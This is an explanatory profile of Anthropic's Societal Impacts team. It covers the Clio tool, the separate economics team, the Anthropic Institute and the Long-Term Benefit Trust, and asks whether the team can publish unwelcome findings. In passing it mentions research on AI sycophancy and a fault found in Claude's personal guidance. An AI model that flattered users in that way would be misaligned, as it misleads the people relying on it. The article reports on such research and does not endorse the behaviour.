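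The team had closer ties with colleagues at its own level. For example, it ran election tests for the safety staff, and groups across the company came to use Clio to see how well safeguards and training were working. An internal channel called Clio Alerts shows what each group is doing with the tool, and Ganguli told Field that he often stares at it. The link with the Policy team was partly personal, because Clark ran that team and had recruited Ganguli.

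### Economics becomes a separate team

Field reported that in December 2025 Handa and Stern were still working on economics as members of the Societal Impacts team. Three months later Anthropic listed Economic Research as a separate team. The economist Anton Korinek was joining it, on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how very powerful AI could change economic activity. By November 2026 the Index had moved to the newer team. Anthropic presents it as that team's work on the team's web page, *Economics*, alongside other studies and funding for outside research.

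Anthropic does not seem to have explained when or why the split happened. The reason may be that Clio could not answer all the questions Anthropic wanted to study. Clio can show which tasks people bring to Claude, but Anthropic now also wants to know how AI affects economic growth, how the gains could be shared, and how people will become experts if AI does the work that used to train juniors. Those questions call for economists and data from outside the company.

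### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). It combined Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. The Institute started with about 30 staff (Field, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*), and Clark expected it to double in size every year. If Societal Impacts still had nine members, it made up a little under a third of the Institute.

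Clark became Head of Public Benefit and handed the Policy team to Sarah Heck, previously Anthropic's head of external affairs. He told Field he had been thinking about such a role since November, largely because AI was progressing so fast. He felt he had spent more of 2025 on policy matters, such as the California AI bill SB 53, than on AI research and other subjects he wanted to pursue.

The change partly separated the team from the company's dealings with governments. In the announcement, Anthropic gave the Policy team the subjects on which the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and energy costs, and promised that the Institute would report "candidly" on what it learned. But the Institute's head had just spent more than five years making Anthropic's case to governments, so the separation was less clear in personnel than in formal structure.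 The announcement also did not specify whether Ganguli would report directly to Clark.

In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, an agenda dated 7 May, Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas and linked Societal Impacts to one of them, "AI systems in the wild". The team is to study how AI might alter the people and institutions that use it. Several of the questions could have awkward answers for a company that sells a chatbot:

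- If a large part of the population consults the same few models, do people's beliefs and writing become more alike?
- Do people lose the habit of critical thinking as they defer more to AI?
- How much does a model's constitution influence its behaviour once people are using it?
- Could other researchers, and not just AI companies, get an easy way to study real use?

The same part of the agenda covers AI agents, including how they behave towards one another and which existing laws might apply to them. The team is building better software for observing Anthropic's platform and tools for large interview studies. The interviews address a gap Clark described to Field in March, when he said his researchers had measured persuasion and sycophancy but had spent less time talking to people about their own experiences. He also said the Institute would study emotional dependence on AI.

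Anthropic wrote the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important input to the Trust. When the Trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

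In principle, then, a finding that managers preferred to ignore could reach the trustees, who can replace most of the directors. However, the agenda contains no procedure for this and gives the trustees no say over what the Institute publishes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His criticism is about the company as a whole, but it weakens the idea that the Trust protects the team.

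So far, the team and the Trust have little visible connection. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) opens with a foreword in which Daniela Amodei uses stories from the team's 81,000 interviews, and closes with a commentary from the Trust. Neither is evidence that the trustees have acted on the team's research.

Societal Impacts is probably still part of the Institute, since no report of a move seems to have appeared. The May agenda is the latest clear statement that the team belongs there. In June the Institute's own page named no teams. In November the Economics page linked to the Institute and the Societal Impacts page did not, but the missing link does not prove that the team had left. On 1 December Anthropic's research index still listed the three teams separately, as it might whether or not they shared a boss.

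### "Inconvenient truths"

Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and to share them with Anthropic's leaders and the public. Besides a moral reason, he gave a practical one, that honesty would earn the trust of the public and policymakers.

The best-known example came from Clio. Working with the Safeguards team, McCain and Tamkin used it to look for harmful or inappropriate uses of Claude and to check how well Anthropic's existing monitoring worked. They found people generating pornographic stories. They also found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam designed to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters meant to flag misuse, had missed the bots, though Field's wording leaves open whether they had missed the stories too. The team published the results,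 hoping other companies would look for similar gaps in their own systems.

Anthropic then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and began working out how to watch for problems it had not yet identified. McCain said that Clio became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack" after the paper came out. He had been "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about where the company's systems fell short.

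This is good evidence that the team can publish an embarrassing result, but the embarrassment was mild. The people at fault were users breaking the rules, the company could fix the problem, and the paper also introduced a tool that Anthropic was proud of. Evidence that a popular and profitable feature was harming ordinary customers would have been harder to publish. The 2026 work on personal guidance came closer to that because it found a fault in Claude itself, but the researchers could also report an improved model.

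The separate economics team has published something comparable. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior technical positions had made up a smaller share of the company's hiring while its use of AI agents grew. By August, the agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. The study is candid about a subject that worries many people, and Anthropic had no obvious need to publish it. But it came out ten days before Anthropic filed to sell shares, and investors could also read it as an advertisement, because it also found that staff were producing more code and closing more sales per person.

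Published findings also can't show what a company has held back. None of the people Field interviewed described a blocked or softened paper, and no such case seems to have become public since. But a researcher whose paper had been blocked might not be free to discuss it, especially with public relations staff listening.

### How far does the support go?

Ganguli told Field, "I've never felt not supported by our executive or leadership team ..." He added that the team had always had full backing, "no matter what". Others on the team were also unworried, mostly because they had not yet had a reason to worry.

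Anthropic must still approve the team's work. Field doesn't explain who gives approval, on what grounds they can refuse it, or whether they ever have. The grounds matter because the team could still publish widely if reviewers only checked that papers exposed no user's private data, but not if they also checked whether a paper might hurt sales. Field saw the company's caution firsthand. Most of the San Francisco office was closed to visitors, and Anthropic refused a request to see the team's desks or even photograph them with the screens blacked out. AI companies have ordinary security reasons for such rules, so the rules are better evidence that outsiders have limited ability to check the team's account than that Anthropic censors its research.

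Anthropic was already under considerable political pressure when Field wrote the profile. The Trump administration had barred the federal government from buying what it called "woke AI", and Anthropic had since described its efforts to make Claude more politically even-handed. The company had also opposed a plan to suspend state AI laws. This angered David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and Amodei then put out a statement stressing where Anthropic and the administration agreed. Field thought a particularly unwelcome report could upset this balance. The team could easily produce one, since it studies bias, elections and political advice.

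Days before the Institute's launch, Anthropic sued the government for designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that would bar its clients from using its technology in their work for the Department of Defense. The company alleged that the government was illegally punishing it for refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In court filings, it said the designation put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, and several billion in the worst case. Clark told Field that the dispute had not "directly changed" the research agenda but had confirmed the decision to tell the public more. In October, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Pentagon was among the risks Anthropic described to investors.

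The team also has to compete for the computing power that its Clio and interview studies need. Clark said that, apart from what it reserves for training the largest models, Anthropic divides its computing power week by week according to "what seems most important". The Institute therefore has no guaranteed share. Clark did not expect conflicts, but under this arrangement the company could slow an unwelcome project without forbidding it.

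Clark responded to the commercial worry by saying that "people tend to buy trust". He argued that safety research helps businesses trust Anthropic, so the company has always seen it as "not a cost center but a profit center". He added that the founders had similar values about disclosure, and that he and Amodei had agreed the previous week that transparency is important even when it causes public relations problems.

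The argument is plausible for most of what the team has published. A bank choosing a chatbot may well prefer a supplier that reports its own faults. But this gives the company a reason to publish only when the trust it gains is worth more than the sales it loses. In the hardest cases it isn't, and the team has to rely on the founders' values, which are the other half of Clark's answer.

Those values still matter a lot now that Anthropic is a listed company. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, reported in November that it had floated on the Nasdaq. Under the structure in the S-1, a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Trust elects most of the board, so new investors would struggle to force Anthropic to close or quieten the team. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation,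 so its directors must weigh the public good and the people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' money. This allows them to publish a costly finding but doesn't oblige them to. Clark, one of the seven, is both the team's most powerful ally and a part-owner with much to lose from bad news, although he has pledged 80% of his shares to charity.

### Critics and counterparts

In The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, his introduction to a December 2025 podcast episode with Field, Nilay Patel asked whether the team could stay independent, "or even exist at all", while publishing unflattering findings about its employer's products. He compared it to Meta's trust and safety teams. In his account, Meta repeatedly invested in these teams, but each time the resources eventually ran out and the products changed little in response to the research.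 He wondered whether Anthropic's team would look good on paper "until the team quietly goes away".

A year later the team still exists, as part of a larger group led by a founder. That counts against the worst version of Patel's worry, though a year is short compared with the history he described. Patel and Field also work for the same outlet, and detailed criticism of this team from anyone else is hard to find.

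According to Field, the team had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors in late 2025. Most had safety teams, but these dealt with direct harms such as scams and bioweapons. OpenAI did do some research on wider questions, though. Zoë Hitzig, one of the Institute's first recruits, studied AI's social and economic effects there and left after the company decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Competitors may have set up similar groups during 2026. If the team has no counterpart, its publications can't be judged against those of a similar group at a rival.

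Outside researchers could provide a different kind of check. When Anthropic described its pilot with outside groups in August 2026, it acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. Public collections of chats avoid that problem but lean towards casual use. The pilot let outsiders study subjects the team had not picked and interpret the results themselves, but they still needed the company's cooperation because Anthropic ran the data collection.
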